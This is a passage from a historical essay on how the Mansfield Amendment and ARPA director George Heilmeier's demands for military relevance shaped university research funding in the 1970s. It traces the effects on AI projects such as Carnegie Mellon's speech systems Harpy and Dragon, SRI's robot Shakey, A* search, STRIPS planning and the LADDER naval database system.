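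The two versions often differed greatly on military aims. One professor was studying amorphous semiconductors, materials whose atoms are not arranged in a regular crystal. The Army's description linked his work to the light-sensitive parts of night-vision devices. He called this a misstatement of the facts and wrote that "absolutely no connection can be made" between his studies and that use. He later conceded that he could not completely rule out a contribution, but thought it no more likely than if NSF or NASA had paid for the work.

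The Army official who had written the description stood by it. He said that he and his colleagues wrote such statements because Congress wanted to see military relevance, but that the reasons they gave were the same ones the Army had for funding the work before the Amendment. His chief scientist remarked that "Basic research, like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder," and thought both sides had a point.

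The Pentagon attributed the differences to its instructions to applicants, which did not ask professors to describe the military relevance of their research. Most professors therefore left it out, and defense officials added it to the department's own descriptions, which they used to screen projects. The department admitted that there was some truth in the charge that the Amendment had provoked the differences.

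This arrangement let professors go on presenting their work on campus as pure research and let officials show Congress a military purpose. One Pentagon official also worried that asking professors to state military uses would publicize the department's weaknesses. But the arrangement also meant that a professor's funding could depend on a promise he had not made and might not have seen.

Glantz and Albers argued that the services knew what they wanted and chose research accordingly, not that the military purposes were invented. The Army, for example, wanted to move soldiers over difficult terrain. It planned new helicopters for this, which needed lighter materials, so it paid a Stanford group to study composite aircraft structures. Sometimes the military wanted only a by-product. The Navy had no apparent use for most of the physics done with Stanford's superconducting accelerator, but it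 was interested in the large refrigerator that cooled the machine, because similar equipment could improve radar and electronic warfare.

The military services received four to ten proposals for each one they could fund, so they could pick those that suited them without telling any professor what to study. By this account, the Amendment did not significantly change defense research at Stanford, because most of the contracts predated the law and already met its test.

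That conclusion is probably right for most of the contracts but too strong as a general rule. The study included only contracts still active in February 1971, so it would have missed any that the services had ended by then. GAO had also found that the Durham office, which was responsible for the night-vision description, had supported a project in algebraic topology, a branch of pure mathematics, for ten years. None of the Army laboratories Durham consulted had said that the work was significant to the Army. In its own first review, Durham judged 78 of its 487 active projects, or 16%, to be insufficiently relevant, so the Amendment did change the rules for the mathematicians whose projects were among them.

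The account also describes the services better than it describes ARPA. The Army, Navy and Air Force research offices asked outside scientists to judge a proposal's merit and military laboratories to judge its usefulness, and both had to approve. ARPA's IPTO did not routinely consult either group.

### Did NSF replace the money?

Mansfield had wanted civilian agencies to pay for more university research, but Congress set up no procedure for moving projects to them. MacArthur told Physics Today that the Defense Department would ask NSF or another agency to pick up good work that failed the test, and would cancel poor work. NSF was not in a strong position to help. For fiscal year 1970, the year of the Amendment, Congress had appropriated $438 million for it, less than the roughly $500 million the president had requested.

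NSF requested $511 million for fiscal year 1971. Its director, William McElroy, said this included $10 million for new proposals, and that he expected proposals from researchers dropped by NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission as well as by the Defense Department. Projects that had lost their funding because of the Amendment would "have to come in and compete with all the other proposals". The $10 million would have covered the disqualified projects' $8.8 million in fiscal 1970 funding, but it was only half of the Defense Department's $20 million cut in university research, and other agencies were cutting too.

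Mansfield's office did not regard this as a failure. Ferris said that he and his colleagues had never intended to transfer the projects themselves. They wanted the money to move to civilian agencies, which would judge the research by their own criteria. He added that the country might have trained too many physicists in specialties narrowly suited to defense, and that the mix of scientists perhaps ought to change.

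Grants became harder to win. The National Science Foundation's *Annual Report 1970* (1971) describes a sharp rise in requests for support in mathematics, physics, astronomy and chemistry, which it attributes largely to changed priorities at other federal agencies. Available funding stayed nearly constant, so NSF had to turn down more proposals.

According to the National Science Foundation's *Annual Report 1971* (1972), its grants for individual research projects fell from $176.0 million in fiscal year 1969 to $161.7 million in 1970 and recovered to $174.6 million in 1971. Part of the fall occurred because NSF moved some costs, such as the operation of research ships, to another heading. But funding for single fields also grew little. Mathematics received $12.7 million in 1969 and $12.9 million in 1971, while physics went from $30.4 million to $31.1 million, and neither increase kept up with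 inflation. McElroy wrote that some of the 1971 increase "merely compensated for research support other agencies were forced to drop".

The gap between other agencies' cuts and NSF's increase was especially large in university physics. Between 1969 and 1970, NSF's funding rose by $16.2 million, while funding from the Defense Department, NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission fell by $51.3 million, according to a White House science office official's calculation reported in Physics Today's *Prospects for physics support continue to deteriorate*. The $16.2 million must include more than research grants, because NSF's project grants in physics fell that year. Most of the gap was unrelated to the Amendment, which did not apply to NASA or the Atomic Energy Commission.

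Section 205 gave NSF no money, but a budget increase followed. According to a short history by the National Science Foundation, the White House budget office offered $100 million more, about half of it for applied research and the rest for NSF's added responsibilities under the Amendment. The history dates the offer to December 1971, but the correct year is probably 1970, since the money was for the fiscal year that began in July 1971. According to the history, the Amendment also ordered NSF to provide the basic research that the military could not, but neither section 203 nor section 205 contained such an order.

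About $50 million would have been several times what the services had withdrawn from the disqualified projects in fiscal year 1970. In return, NSF agreed to phase out its grants for building up university science departments and much of its spending on education. The 1972 budget, as reported by Physics Today, cut the department-building program from $20 million to nothing and graduate fellowships and traineeships from $28.3 million to $20 million. NSF's physics program was to grow from $31 million to $43 million in the same budget, including $1.8 million for the National Magnet Laboratory, which had been a Defense Department responsibility.

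The timing was also poor for researchers who had lost their contracts. The Air Force planned to close most of its disqualified projects by June 30, 1970, a year before NSF's larger budget began. A researcher with a university salary could perhaps wait and apply again, but a group that needed the money to pay its technicians might have broken up by then. GAO finished its work too early to find out whether other funders took over the projects. The Navy and Air Force were still leaving equipment in place then, in case the researchers found new support.

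### The materials laboratories

NSF replaced the money most completely in materials science, where it took over research from ARPA, which had not disqualified any of it. In 1960 ARPA had begun funding interdisciplinary laboratories at universities, where physicists, chemists and engineers studied materials together. DARPA's *Materials Science* lists Cornell, Pennsylvania and Northwestern as the first three, and nine more followed. Over ten years the twelve laboratories cost ARPA an average of $17 million a year.

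Physics Today's *NSF may pick up ARPA's interdisciplinary laboratories* reported in February 1971 that ARPA wanted NSF to take over about $12.8 million of this from fiscal year 1972. ARPA would keep about $4 million for buildings and some remaining research. NSF put the full $12.8 million in its budget, so on paper the laboratories lost almost no funding. NSF made them part of a new materials division and renamed them Materials Research Laboratories in 1972.

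The Amendment was only one reason for the transfer. An ARPA spokesman said that the agency's practice was to start a field, get it growing and then leave, and that people had discussed a transfer five or six years earlier. He also mentioned tight budgets and Congress's wish for NSF to support more basic research. But a relevance test was hard to apply to the laboratories, because each university received a large sum and divided it among many investigators, who had considerable freedom and did mostly basic research. ARPA could usually justify a laboratory as a whole, but Mansfield had insisted that every project be justified, and it was almost impossible to show that each investigator's work was relevant.

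The materials laboratories had an advantage because NSF wanted them. Edward Todd, an NSF official, argued that the country should not do less materials research just because the military no longer needed it. Another official, Edward Creutz, said that NSF's small staff found it easier to handle "bigger chunks of science". This helps to explain why twelve established laboratories found a new sponsor while individual mathematicians had to compete for grants. ARPA paid for AI in much the same way as it had paid for the materials laboratories, with large contracts that let the laboratory choose its projects, and by 1975 it hoped to pass basic AI research to NSF as well.

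## What did ARPA ask of AI researchers in the 1970s?

From 1975, ARPA asked the AI laboratories to show that their work could solve military problems soon, preferably with an armed service ready to pay for the results. George Heilmeier, who became ARPA's director around the start of that year, set the new terms. The AI budget now had to cover applications as well as research, though ARPA did not at first plan to cut it, and officials hoped that NSF would take over much of the basic work. In the messages and interviews that record the change, nobody at ARPA gives the Mansfield Amendment or section 204 as the reason.

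### Closer scrutiny before Heilmeier

According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Heilmeier's term was the first prominent example of ARPA taking a narrow view of what was useful to the military. But the laboratories had lost some of their freedom before he arrived.

In *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991), Newell recalled that Carnegie Mellon wrote no proposals for two or three years around 1969, because ARPA had committed its money that far ahead, and that he and his colleagues "forgot how to write proposals". In the 1970s they had to apply every year and justify the work more fully. In about 1972 Lawrence Roberts, who ran IPTO, told Newell that he would have to hold Carnegie Mellon at $1.5 million a year because the group had grown so large that people were starting to ask questions about it.

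Newell found a way around the limit. Stephen Crocker, a program manager at IPTO, could offer another $200,000 if Carnegie Mellon worked on symbolic descriptions of computers, so Newell suggested to a colleague that they "cut a deal" to recast his research. Newell had never done this before and thought it a little dicey, but he said that a lot of later work at the university grew out of the project.

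ARPA was changing its policy on AI by 1973. That May, McCarthy drafted a letter about it to Stephen Lukasik, the agency's director. Crocker and Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford, had tried to explain the new policy to the heads of the main laboratories, including Minsky and Newell. The group came away with different impressions of what ARPA wanted, but understood that the change would be large. Some later writers may have been thinking of this change when they described a 1973 law.

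### Heilmeier's questions

Heilmeier, an engineer, spent the 1960s at RCA Laboratories, where he worked on the first liquid crystal displays. He then went to the Pentagon and became an assistant director under Foster, the research chief who had defended broad military support for science against Mansfield. In an interview, Heilmeier (2007) said that Foster taught him about the role of technology in national security. His ideas about ARPA therefore came more from Foster, Mansfield's main opponent, than from Mansfield.

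Heilmeier read every ARPA order before signing it. An order was the last document an office needed before it could fund a project, and some earlier directors had stopped reading them. He wrote comments on the orders, sent them back and went to talk to the officials responsible. He and his staff also agreed on a standard set of questions for any project, which they called "the Catechism". Researchers had to answer them without jargon. The second column of the table lists the kinds of work for which each question would be hard to answer.

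| Heilmeier's question | What it tends to rule out |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do? | Research with no stated aim, or with an aim that only specialists can understand |
| How do people do it today, and what are the limits of current practice? | Work that repeats existing methods or addresses a problem nobody has yet |
| What is new in your approach, and why do you think it can succeed? | Routine improvements, and hunches that the researchers cannot yet defend |
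| If you succeed beyond your wildest dreams, what difference will it make to national security? | Research of purely scientific or civilian value |
| What are the risks, and how will you reduce them? | Projects whose researchers do not know what could go wrong |
| How long will it take, what will it cost, and what are the midterm and final exams? | Open-ended research, and work whose success nobody can test on a set date |

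The question about national security is a relevance test, but in some ways an easier one than section 203. In answering it, researchers could assume their work would succeed completely, and they did not have to show a direct connection to a specific military function. However, section 203 had never required a schedule or a test of the results.

The Stanford laboratory's 1969 proposal would have had good answers to some of these questions. Building a robot that could assemble blocks was a clear aim, with an obvious final test of success. But McCarthy and his colleagues had named no military use in the introduction, and they could not have said how long fully solving the AI problem would take or what it would cost.

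Heilmeier's questions do not necessarily favor quick results. His own priorities, which he called "silver bullets", included an aircraft that radar could hardly detect and high-energy lasers in space. The aircraft flew while he was director, but by his own account nobody had built the lasers thirty years later. He was less patient with AI, and cared about what ARPA could do with it "now, not 20 years from now". He seems to have made this judgment about AI specifically, since he accepted much riskier projects in other fields.

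### The Easter Message

The best record of what Heilmeier wanted from AI is Licklider's Easter Message. Licklider, then in his second term as head of ARPA's IPTO, started writing it on Easter Sunday, March 30, 1975, added to it after meeting with Heilmeier the next day, and sent it on April 2. The recipients included McCarthy, Newell, Feigenbaum, Patrick Winston at MIT and Nils Nilsson at SRI.

Licklider told AI researchers that ARPA's management was placing less and less value on basic research and wanted applied work on the Defense Department's pressing problems. Heilmeier was pressing IPTO to "redirect" university AI research to such problems. He wanted research to have a military "buyer" who would take it over once the idea was well developed. Defense agencies call this handover to a paying service "transition". ARPA's management also judged IPTO's programs by asking for the opinions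 of defense offices that might eventually use the results.

Heilmeier had given IPTO a list of useful things it could do:

- get computers to read Morse code through noise and other signals
- detect key words in a stream of speech
- develop systems that understand speech, if the military had a clear use for them
- solve the Defense Department's "software problem"
- make a real contribution to command and control
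- help another ARPA office with sonar

Licklider regretted that the list left out some of his own priorities, which were also practical. He wanted a system to guide poorly trained mechanics through the repair of complex equipment, automatic interpretation of photographs, and software without the excessive cost, delays and errors. Both men wanted AI to help the armed forces, but they disagreed about how soon, and about whether to start from the military's current problems or from new methods that might solve many problems later.

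Licklider described this as a difference between two frames of reference. He took it as an axiom that computers able to understand language would have profound consequences for the military. Heilmeier did not assume this, and wanted to know who in the department needed the work and would pay for it now. Licklider and his staff had briefed him at every opportunity, and one of Licklider's colleagues joked that they were "slowly holding our own with George". Licklider called Heilmeier bright, energetic and generous with his time, but they had not persuaded him.

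After Monday's meeting, Licklider was more specific. ARPA wanted to stop funding AI in an open-ended way and redirect most of the research toward testing how well the field could already serve real defense needs. Heilmeier also wanted NSF or another agency to take over support for basic AI research, or at least pay a fairer share, and he told IPTO to start discussing this with other agencies. ARPA would try to avoid damaging the field during the change, but some laboratories would get only short contract extensions, such as six months, while IPTO redirected their work.

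New research on computer terminals escaped this pressure because IPTO had planned it with definite uses and a route for handing over the results.

### A level budget with more to pay for

IPTO's total budget for AI and related work was to stay the same for now, but some of it now had to go to applications. Heilmeier had not said how much, though Licklider expected him to set definite amounts if IPTO moved too slowly.

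A hypothetical example shows how this could affect exploratory research. Suppose a laboratory receives $1 million a year from ARPA. It spends $400,000 on its computer and support staff and $600,000 on 20 researchers, at $30,000 each, who choose their own problems. ARPA renews the contract at $1 million but asks for a program that reads Morse code. The program requires six of the researchers, at a total of $180,000, and $60,000 of radio equipment and recordings. The computer and support staff still cost $400,000, so $360,000 remains for exploratory research, enough for 12 researchers.

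The laboratory's income has not changed, but it now has 12 exploratory researchers instead of 20, a cut of 40%. If all prices and salaries also rise by 8%, it can afford only nine or ten. NSF could restore the original number with a grant of $240,000 a year at the old prices. Until it does, the laboratory has to let people go or move them to other work.

The short extensions would also favor the Morse code program, which might produce results within six months. A student starting a three-year thesis on knowledge representation would not know whether the laboratory could pay for the rest of it.

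This example leaves out anything of general value that the six researchers might learn from working on Morse code. Real signals are noisy, and a method for handling the noise might also help with speech or vision. The loss to exploratory research therefore depends partly on the applied problem and on whether the researchers have time left to follow up what they find.

### Heilmeier's case

Heilmeier remembered the dispute as one about accountability. He thought some AI research was fine work and some would take a very long time, but that the field was not contributing to national security. By his account, AI researchers told him their job was to do basic research and his was to get them the money. They expected funding without proposals and wrote no reports that he could use to judge their progress. A visitor from one university told him he should not be asking questions at all.

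He wanted ARPA to fund good ideas from anywhere, whether a leading university or "Succotash College". This was a reasonable answer to the old complaint that IPTO gave most of its money to a few favored places, but it displeased some of those places.

Heilmeier also had to defend ARPA's budget in Congress, where some members wanted to move money from research to more urgent weapons programs. He said he had to fight for every dollar. He told Congress which projects were going badly as well as which were going well, against the advice of the Pentagon's legislative staff, and he believed this made ARPA more credible. A useful result from AI would give him a success to report.

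ARPA also needed the armed services to trust it. Heilmeier argued that if the agency quickly solved a problem that mattered to them, they would be more willing to listen when it proposed something as unlikely as an invisible airplane. On this view, a Morse code reader could help protect more ambitious research.

Licklider's message supports part of this case. ARPA had paid for AI for more than ten years, and when someone asked what it had contributed to national defense, most people answered "I don't know" or even "nothing". Any new director would have had trouble defending the program on that basis.

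IPTO's staff answered that AI research had helped to produce time-sharing, ways of correcting a program while it runs, and the pushdown list, a basic way of storing data in which the last item added is the first removed. They also cited programs that performed as well as human experts, such as Dendral, which analyzed chemical compounds, and Macsyma, which did algebra and calculus. Licklider complained that defense officials who asked about the payoff really wanted to know where the intelligent weapons were. Almost any programmer could use the methods on IPTO's list, so it was hard to find one office that would have paid for them in advance.

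Heilmeier's complaint about missing proposals was probably out of date. It fits Newell's memory of Carnegie Mellon around 1969. By 1975, though, the university had been writing yearly proposals for some time, and Stanford was revising a detailed one in response to Licklider's comments.

Heilmeier recalled that the researchers eventually agreed to work on near-term problems that ARPA thought important, and ARPA agreed to continue funding basic AI research. He said that the researchers had been reasonably successful with Morse code and sonar. In April 1975, though, he had wanted other agencies to take over much of the basic research. Either he softened his position later or, 32 years afterwards, he remembered it as softer than it had been. He admitted that he had not understood some of the research and had brought in other people to evaluate it. Asked about regrets, he said that he might have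 spent more time on computer science, where the work took longer to produce results.

### What Licklider conceded

Licklider ended his message with a proposal that gave Heilmeier much of what he wanted. IPTO would "wholeheartedly embrace" the goal of putting new technology to use. It would keep pursuing major scientific advances but spend a much larger share of its money on putting them into service. Companies and military laboratories would join the universities as IPTO contractors and provide them with engineering capability, customers and users.

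He gave reasons for this besides satisfying the director. He admitted IPTO had always had weak connections with the rest of the Defense Department, and thought basic research would improve with feedback from real tests. He thought computer science could not get along "playing so much to itself", as it probably was. With closer ties to users, he wrote, an idea like the spaghetti stack, a way of keeping track of several unfinished computations, might take three years instead of thirty to get from LISP, the language of AI research, to COBOL, the language of business computing.

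Licklider accepted that IPTO's budget might stay level or shrink until the new approach had proved successful. He hoped that each success would then bring in more money for both basic research and applications. The plan depended on this growth, which made it risky for the laboratories, because they would have to move people to applied work at once with no guarantee that funding would later increase.

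He was also unhappy about his own part in it. He had been somewhere between fighting the change and trying to contain it, but decided that neither was workable for an official inside ARPA. He would have to either leave and fight the change or stay and join in. He warned the laboratories that IPTO would press them in ways that were "not natural to my philosophy", but promised not to make them do research they did not want.

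### How McCarthy replied

McCarthy was cooperative at first. In February 1975, before the Easter Message, he thanked Licklider for detailed comments on Stanford's new proposal and promised an introduction that people without scientific training could follow. One of his group leaders said the comments had "restored his faith in the government".

Licklider had asked whether Stanford could leave out all mention of chess, presumably because it would look frivolous to defense officials. McCarthy answered by citing the Russian computer scientist Alexander Kronrod, who had called chess the fruit fly of AI. Geneticists study fruit flies rather than more useful animals, such as elephants, because they can keep large numbers of them in a small space. McCarthy conceded that most chess programs had taught researchers little, because programmers wrote them to win games.

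In March he objected to ARPA's demands for scheduled goals, immediate applications and research that fitted the plans of IPTO's committees. He could meet some of these demands, but thought others would be "disastrous", both for his laboratory and for what the Defense Department should get out of the research. He offered a different military reason for supporting AI, which was that progress might come in sudden breakthroughs, such as a remotely piloted aircraft that could think about tactics as well as a person and at electronic speed. He estimated that if a breakthrough had occurred, there was a more than 90% chance that it would have been in an American laboratory supported by ARPA. The agency had in effect bought insurance against another country making a breakthrough first. He compared this possibility with nuclear fission, which scientists had discovered in Germany just before the Second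 World War.

The insurance argument answers the question of what difference success would make well. McCarthy's estimate was also plausible, at least for breakthroughs in the United States, because ARPA funded so much of the field. But the argument does not show how much ARPA should spend, and it would be just as true after ten more years without a breakthrough, so it was of little use to a director who wanted midterm exams. McCarthy seems to have recognized this, since he said he was not asking for unconditional support and agreed that a better research plan would help.

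On August 25, someone at ARPA, probably Licklider, told McCarthy in an unsigned message that Stanford's revised proposal would cost considerably more than ARPA had available and that one section was still not definite enough. ARPA headquarters was also unwilling to spend so much on formal reasoning, the use of logic to let computers draw conclusions and check proofs. It objected that understanding mathematical proofs had "small bearing on tangible Defense problems". The writer of the message did think that the laboratory's changes to its computer vision research looked very helpful. David Russell, a colonel with a physics doctorate who worked with Licklider and later succeeded him, was also reviewing the proposal. On August 27, Russell (1975) told McCarthy that a final decision would have to wait for a budget review with the director on September 3.

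McCarthy told Licklider that month that he would stop leading the project if he could no longer judge which lines of research were most promising. He considered formal reasoning one of the fundamental problems of AI and believed only Stanford was working on it. He would give up ARPA's money if he could not keep up a viable effort with it.

### What Newell remembered

Newell described a meeting in Washington, soon after Heilmeier became director, at which Heilmeier lectured IPTO's researchers for several hours on how things were going to be. Newell said that nobody argued and that Heilmeier "totally cowed the community." Arthur Norberg, the historian interviewing Newell, had heard from others about a meeting near Dulles airport where researchers did challenge Heilmeier. There may have been two meetings, or people may have remembered the same meeting differently.

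Newell also believed that Heilmeier had announced on arrival that ARPA would no longer fund university research. Newell had never seen this in writing, and neither had Norberg. The Easter Message suggests a more limited policy, since Heilmeier was holding the AI budget steady and redirecting university groups.

According to Newell, Heilmeier then forced Licklider out and chose Russell without consulting the researchers. But Licklider had already been thinking of going back to MIT in September 1975. He feared that if he left before finding a strong successor, Heilmeier would appoint someone who strongly favored applications. Newell said that Russell turned out to be reasonable, but that his appointment caused "shock waves". Earlier IPTO directors had been leading computer scientists, and researchers had trusted their taste even when they disagreed with them.

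Newell tried to be fair to Heilmeier. When Newell complained, Heilmeier answered that researchers did not know what he had to do to keep their programs going. Newell had seen some of the pressure on ARPA himself. He remembered a congressional staff member, a computer engineer by training, who did not believe that anyone could do research on software and who fought ARPA's computing programs for years. Licklider's message also mentions an important staff member who opposed software research.

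The extra justification took researchers a lot of time. Newell spent several nights a week exchanging messages with Licklider over the ARPANET, the agency's computer network, often to help him defend AI. Sometimes Licklider asked at eleven at night for material he needed in Congress the next morning. By the time Newell took a sabbatical in 1976, he was "black angry" about years of work that had kept him from science.

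### Did anyone cite the Amendment?

Licklider in the Easter Message, ARPA's officials in their August replies to Stanford, and Heilmeier in 2007 attributed the change to the needs of the armed forces, complaints from other defense offices and the new director's view of what ARPA was for. They did not mention the Mansfield Amendment or section 204 in these accounts.

When Licklider gave the bad news to researchers he had known for years, he asked them to come to Washington and try to change Heilmeier's mind. This would have made little sense if Heilmeier had simply been obeying a statute. If the law had been the reason, Licklider could easily have told them that Congress left ARPA no choice, but he mentioned Congress mainly because it might cut the budget.

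The Amendment may still have had some indirect influence, since it had led to relevance statements containing claims that a director could check if he read the paperwork closely. But Heilmeier's demands were much harder to meet than those of section 204. Licklider expected AI to interpret satellite photographs automatically, and that alone would probably have satisfied the law, but Heilmeier wanted to know which military office would pay for the work.

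## What happened to AI projects that had to show military use?

ARPA's demand for useful results helped some AI projects and ended others. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon met a difficult numerical target for understanding speech, but ARPA did not pay for a second phase. A program that interpreted sonar signals did about as well as expert analysts. SRI lost funding for its robot Shakey and turned to two more practical projects. In 1975 ARPA funded less work on formal reasoning than Stanford wanted. Related work later led to the programs that now check proofs written by AI.

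Shakey's funding ended in 1972, and the speech and sonar projects began under Roberts. So ARPA was asking for results some years before Heilmeier arrived, though he pushed for them much harder.

### Speech Understanding Research

Roberts started the Speech Understanding Research program in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. According to the National Research Council, he wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His own advisers, including Newell and Licklider, recommended 1,000 words, a quiet room and a limited number of speakers. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, lists what a system had to do within five years:

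- accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many speakers
- handle 1,000 words, in sentences that followed a set grammar and concerned one limited task
- make semantic errors, in which it gets the meaning of a sentence wrong, less than 10% of the time
- use no more than about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech

The last figure meant a computer running 100 million instructions a second could take three seconds to process one second of speech. This was ambitious, since almost nobody had experience with connected speech in 1971.

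Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund five more. The main groups were at Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Bolt, Beranek and Newman, and the System Development Corporation, a defense contractor.

The targets left researchers free to choose their methods. Reddy, who worked on most of Carnegie Mellon's systems, counted 10 to 15 design decisions with three to ten options each, which he thought gave between one million and 100 million possible designs. Nobody could judge one decision without a complete system to test it in. The group therefore built several "throw-away" systems, and in each one it deliberately ignored some problems to learn about others.

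| System | First shown | Approach | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-I | June 1972 | Separate modules for sound, grammar and meaning propose words and check each other's proposals | 69% of sentences over a range of tasks, 21% on a chess task |
| Dragon | April 1974 | One network holds every allowed sentence, with probabilities, and the program searches all paths | 51% of sentences over a range of tasks |
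| Harpy | September 1976 | A similar network without the probabilities, in which the program keeps only the most promising paths | 5% semantic errors on the 1,011-word task |
| Hearsay-II | By the end of the program | Independent modules share their guesses on a common "blackboard" | 16% semantic errors on the 1,011-word task, with the same grammar as Harpy |

The error rates of the first two systems are not directly comparable with those of the last two, because the tasks differed and a sentence can contain a wrong word without losing its meaning.

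### How Harpy worked

Before recognizing any speech, Harpy compiled the grammar, the pronunciations of all the words and the ways sounds change where words meet into one large network. Each path through the network was one way of pronouncing one allowed sentence. Lowerre (1976), in *The Harpy speech recognition system*, explains that applying the word-boundary rules at this stage meant the program didn't have to repeat them during recognition. Harpy also learned pronunciations and sound patterns from recordings, with some human help.

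Harpy divided speech into short segments and compared each one with stored patterns of that speaker's sounds. It used a method called beam search, which kept the best path so far and those that scored almost as well after each segment, and permanently dropped the rest.

In a simplified example, any of ten words can come next at each point in a five-word sentence. A program that scores every possible beginning separately has to score 10 one-word beginnings, 100 two-word beginnings and so on up to 100,000 complete sentences, or 111,110 in all. A program that keeps only the best 20 after each word scores 10, then 100, then 200 for each of the last three words, or 710 in all. But a mumbled first word can push the correct sentence out of the best 20, and the program cannot go back for it.

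On a task in which speakers asked for documents using a 1,011-word vocabulary, Harpy got 3% of words and 5% of meanings wrong. It ran about ten times faster than the target required. Reddy called the program one of the few cases in AI research where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget.

Harpy achieved this result under fairly favorable conditions. It had to learn each speaker's sounds in advance. On strings of spoken digits, its error rate rose from 2% to 7% when it used general patterns for 20 speakers, half of them new to it, and to 11% over the telephone. It could not understand a sentence outside its network, and Reddy admitted that the design needed a lot of memory and would be hard to extend beyond 10,000 words.

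### Why ARPA did not pay for a second phase

Nobody had worked out the details of the final tests when the program began. The National Research Council reports that people at ARPA and in the AI community disagreed about how the tests were run, and that some of them, including ARPA managers, thought the program had failed. ARPA then ended the program instead of continuing it for the second five years.

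A speech system's score depended partly on the grammar used to test it. Hearsay-II got 16% of meanings wrong with the simple grammar Harpy used and 26% wrong with a more complex one. A researcher could therefore get a better score by restricting what people were allowed to say, so people could still argue about what meeting a numerical target proved. Harpy's 5% error rate was a real achievement on its task, but a skeptic could reasonably ask how well Harpy would handle ordinary English.

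ARPA might have stopped funding the speech program anyway. Eighteen months before Harpy's demonstration, Licklider reported that its managers were criticizing the program because it was not tied to projects that the armed services would take over. Heilmeier had been "very cool" toward it until the week of Licklider's report, when he put speech understanding on his list on the condition that the military had a clear use for it. The 1971 targets did not include a military user, so meeting them could not satisfy this condition.

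ARPA let its speech research program run its full term and then declined to fund the next phase. A popular story, probably a garbled version of this, says that ARPA was disappointed with Carnegie Mellon's speech research and cancelled its $3 million annual grant in 1974. Accounts from the time and from participants contradict that story. Licklider described the program as active in April 1975, and Reddy's group demonstrated Harpy in September 1976. The $3 million was the yearly budget for all the groups in the program. Newell remembered ARPA limiting Carnegie Mellon to $1.5 million a year for all its computing research in about 1972, so the university could hardly have received twice that for speech alone.

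### What became of the speech methods

Beam search became a standard method. Later speech recognizers and translation programs used it because both have to choose among a huge number of possible word sequences.

The Dragon system had even more influence, although it was much slower than Hearsay-I. James Baker, who wrote it, treated speech as a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which an unseen sequence produces an observed signal. The unseen sequence was the words and sounds the speaker intended, and the program calculated the most probable one from the microphone signal. Harpy kept Dragon's network but dropped its probabilities, and Reddy wrote that Carnegie Mellon's later systems did not use the Markov model. Statistical models nevertheless dominated speech recognition from the 1980s until neural networks replaced them.

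Industry kept this approach going. James and Janet Baker joined IBM in 1975, where they built a 1,000-word system that took about an hour to decode one sentence. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982. DARPA returned to large-scale speech research in 1984 and gave the company the first of several contracts in 1986. In 1997, Dragon sold a general dictation program with a 23,000-word vocabulary.

This time DARPA and the researchers agreed on the tests beforehand. The agency held annual evaluations on common tasks, and the groups quickly adopted whatever worked best. The National Research Council notes that this may also have narrowed the range of methods researchers tried. An approach like Dragon's in 1974, which was promising but five to ten times slower than its predecessor, might struggle to survive a yearly ranking.

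### SRI gives up its robot

Charles Rosen of SRI proposed an intelligent robot in 1964, and ARPA began to support the project in 1966. SRI described the project's aim as automatons that could gather, process and transmit information "in a hostile environment", which suggests a military use. Six years later the team had Shakey, which DARPA's *Shakey the Robot* describes as the first mobile robot with enough AI to navigate by itself through a set of rooms.

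ARPA stopped funding Shakey, SRI's robot, in 1972. Nilsson, who helped build Shakey, covers the end of the project in his history *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), under the heading "Shakey Runs into Funding Troubles". According to the National Research Council, SRI was heavily criticized despite its real achievements because ARPA's expectations had changed. Shakey was slow and operated in specially prepared rooms, which was a disappointment because the original description had involved a hostile environment.

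Two of the methods developed for Shakey turned out to be much more useful than the robot. One is A* (pronounced "A star"), a way to find the shortest route. For each point that it could explore next, the program adds the distance already traveled to an estimate of the distance remaining:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the length of the best known route from the start to point n, and h(n) is the estimated distance from n to the goal. The program always explores the point with the lowest total next. Suppose Shakey can continue from either of two doors. The first is 4 meters from the start and at least 7 from the goal, and the second is 6 meters from the start and at least 3 from the goal. The totals are 11 and 9, so Shakey tries the second door first, although it is farther from the start. If the estimates are never too high, the first complete route the program selects is the shortest one.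 Navigation software and computer games still use A* and its variants.

The other method is STRIPS, a planning program. It describes each action by what must be true beforehand, what becomes true afterwards and what stops being true. To push a box into the next room, for example, the robot must be beside the box and the door must be open. The program can then search for a series of actions that leads to the goal. Later planning programs adopted this way of describing actions.

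*Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) calls the robot a seminal contribution to AI. Nilsson and Peter Hart, two of the paper's four authors, had helped build it, but DARPA now agrees and includes Shakey in a timeline of its innovations.

### The maintenance consultant and the naval databases

After Shakey, the SRI group worked for ARPA on a "computer-based consultant" that would talk an inexperienced mechanic through a repair, as an expert standing nearby might. Their test case was an air compressor. The consultant resembled the system for poorly trained mechanics that Licklider wanted in 1975, and vehicle maintenance was also one of Heilmeier's priorities.

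The new project carried over some of Shakey's questions, and in two cases its practical task gave the researchers a good scientific question. The consultant needed a plan for taking a compressor apart, so Earl Sacerdoti developed a planner called NOAH, which started with a rough plan, filled in the details and set the order of steps only when it had to. The consultant also needed to know what "it" meant when a mechanic said "it won't come off", so Barbara Grosz studied recorded conversations about the compressor to work out how people keep track of what they are talking about. Her work became an early part of the computational study of dialogue.

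ARPA's interests changed again, and by the second half of the 1970s the group was working on access to naval databases. Its LADDER system let people ask about ships in ordinary English without knowing how the data was organized or which computer held it. LADDER translated the question into a formal request, decided which files it needed, and found copies of them over the ARPANET. A user who had asked for the length of one ship could type just the name of another, and LADDER would fill in the rest of the question.

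LADDER was obviously useful and was intended for the Navy. It also had commercial descendants. Gary Hendrix, who wrote its language software, later founded Symantec and sold a database program that accepted questions in English. The Stanford Daily's *Obituary* of Nilsson calls the earlier consultant a precursor of Apple's Siri. The two had a similar aim, but the description is generous because Siri came out of a much later DARPA project at SRI.

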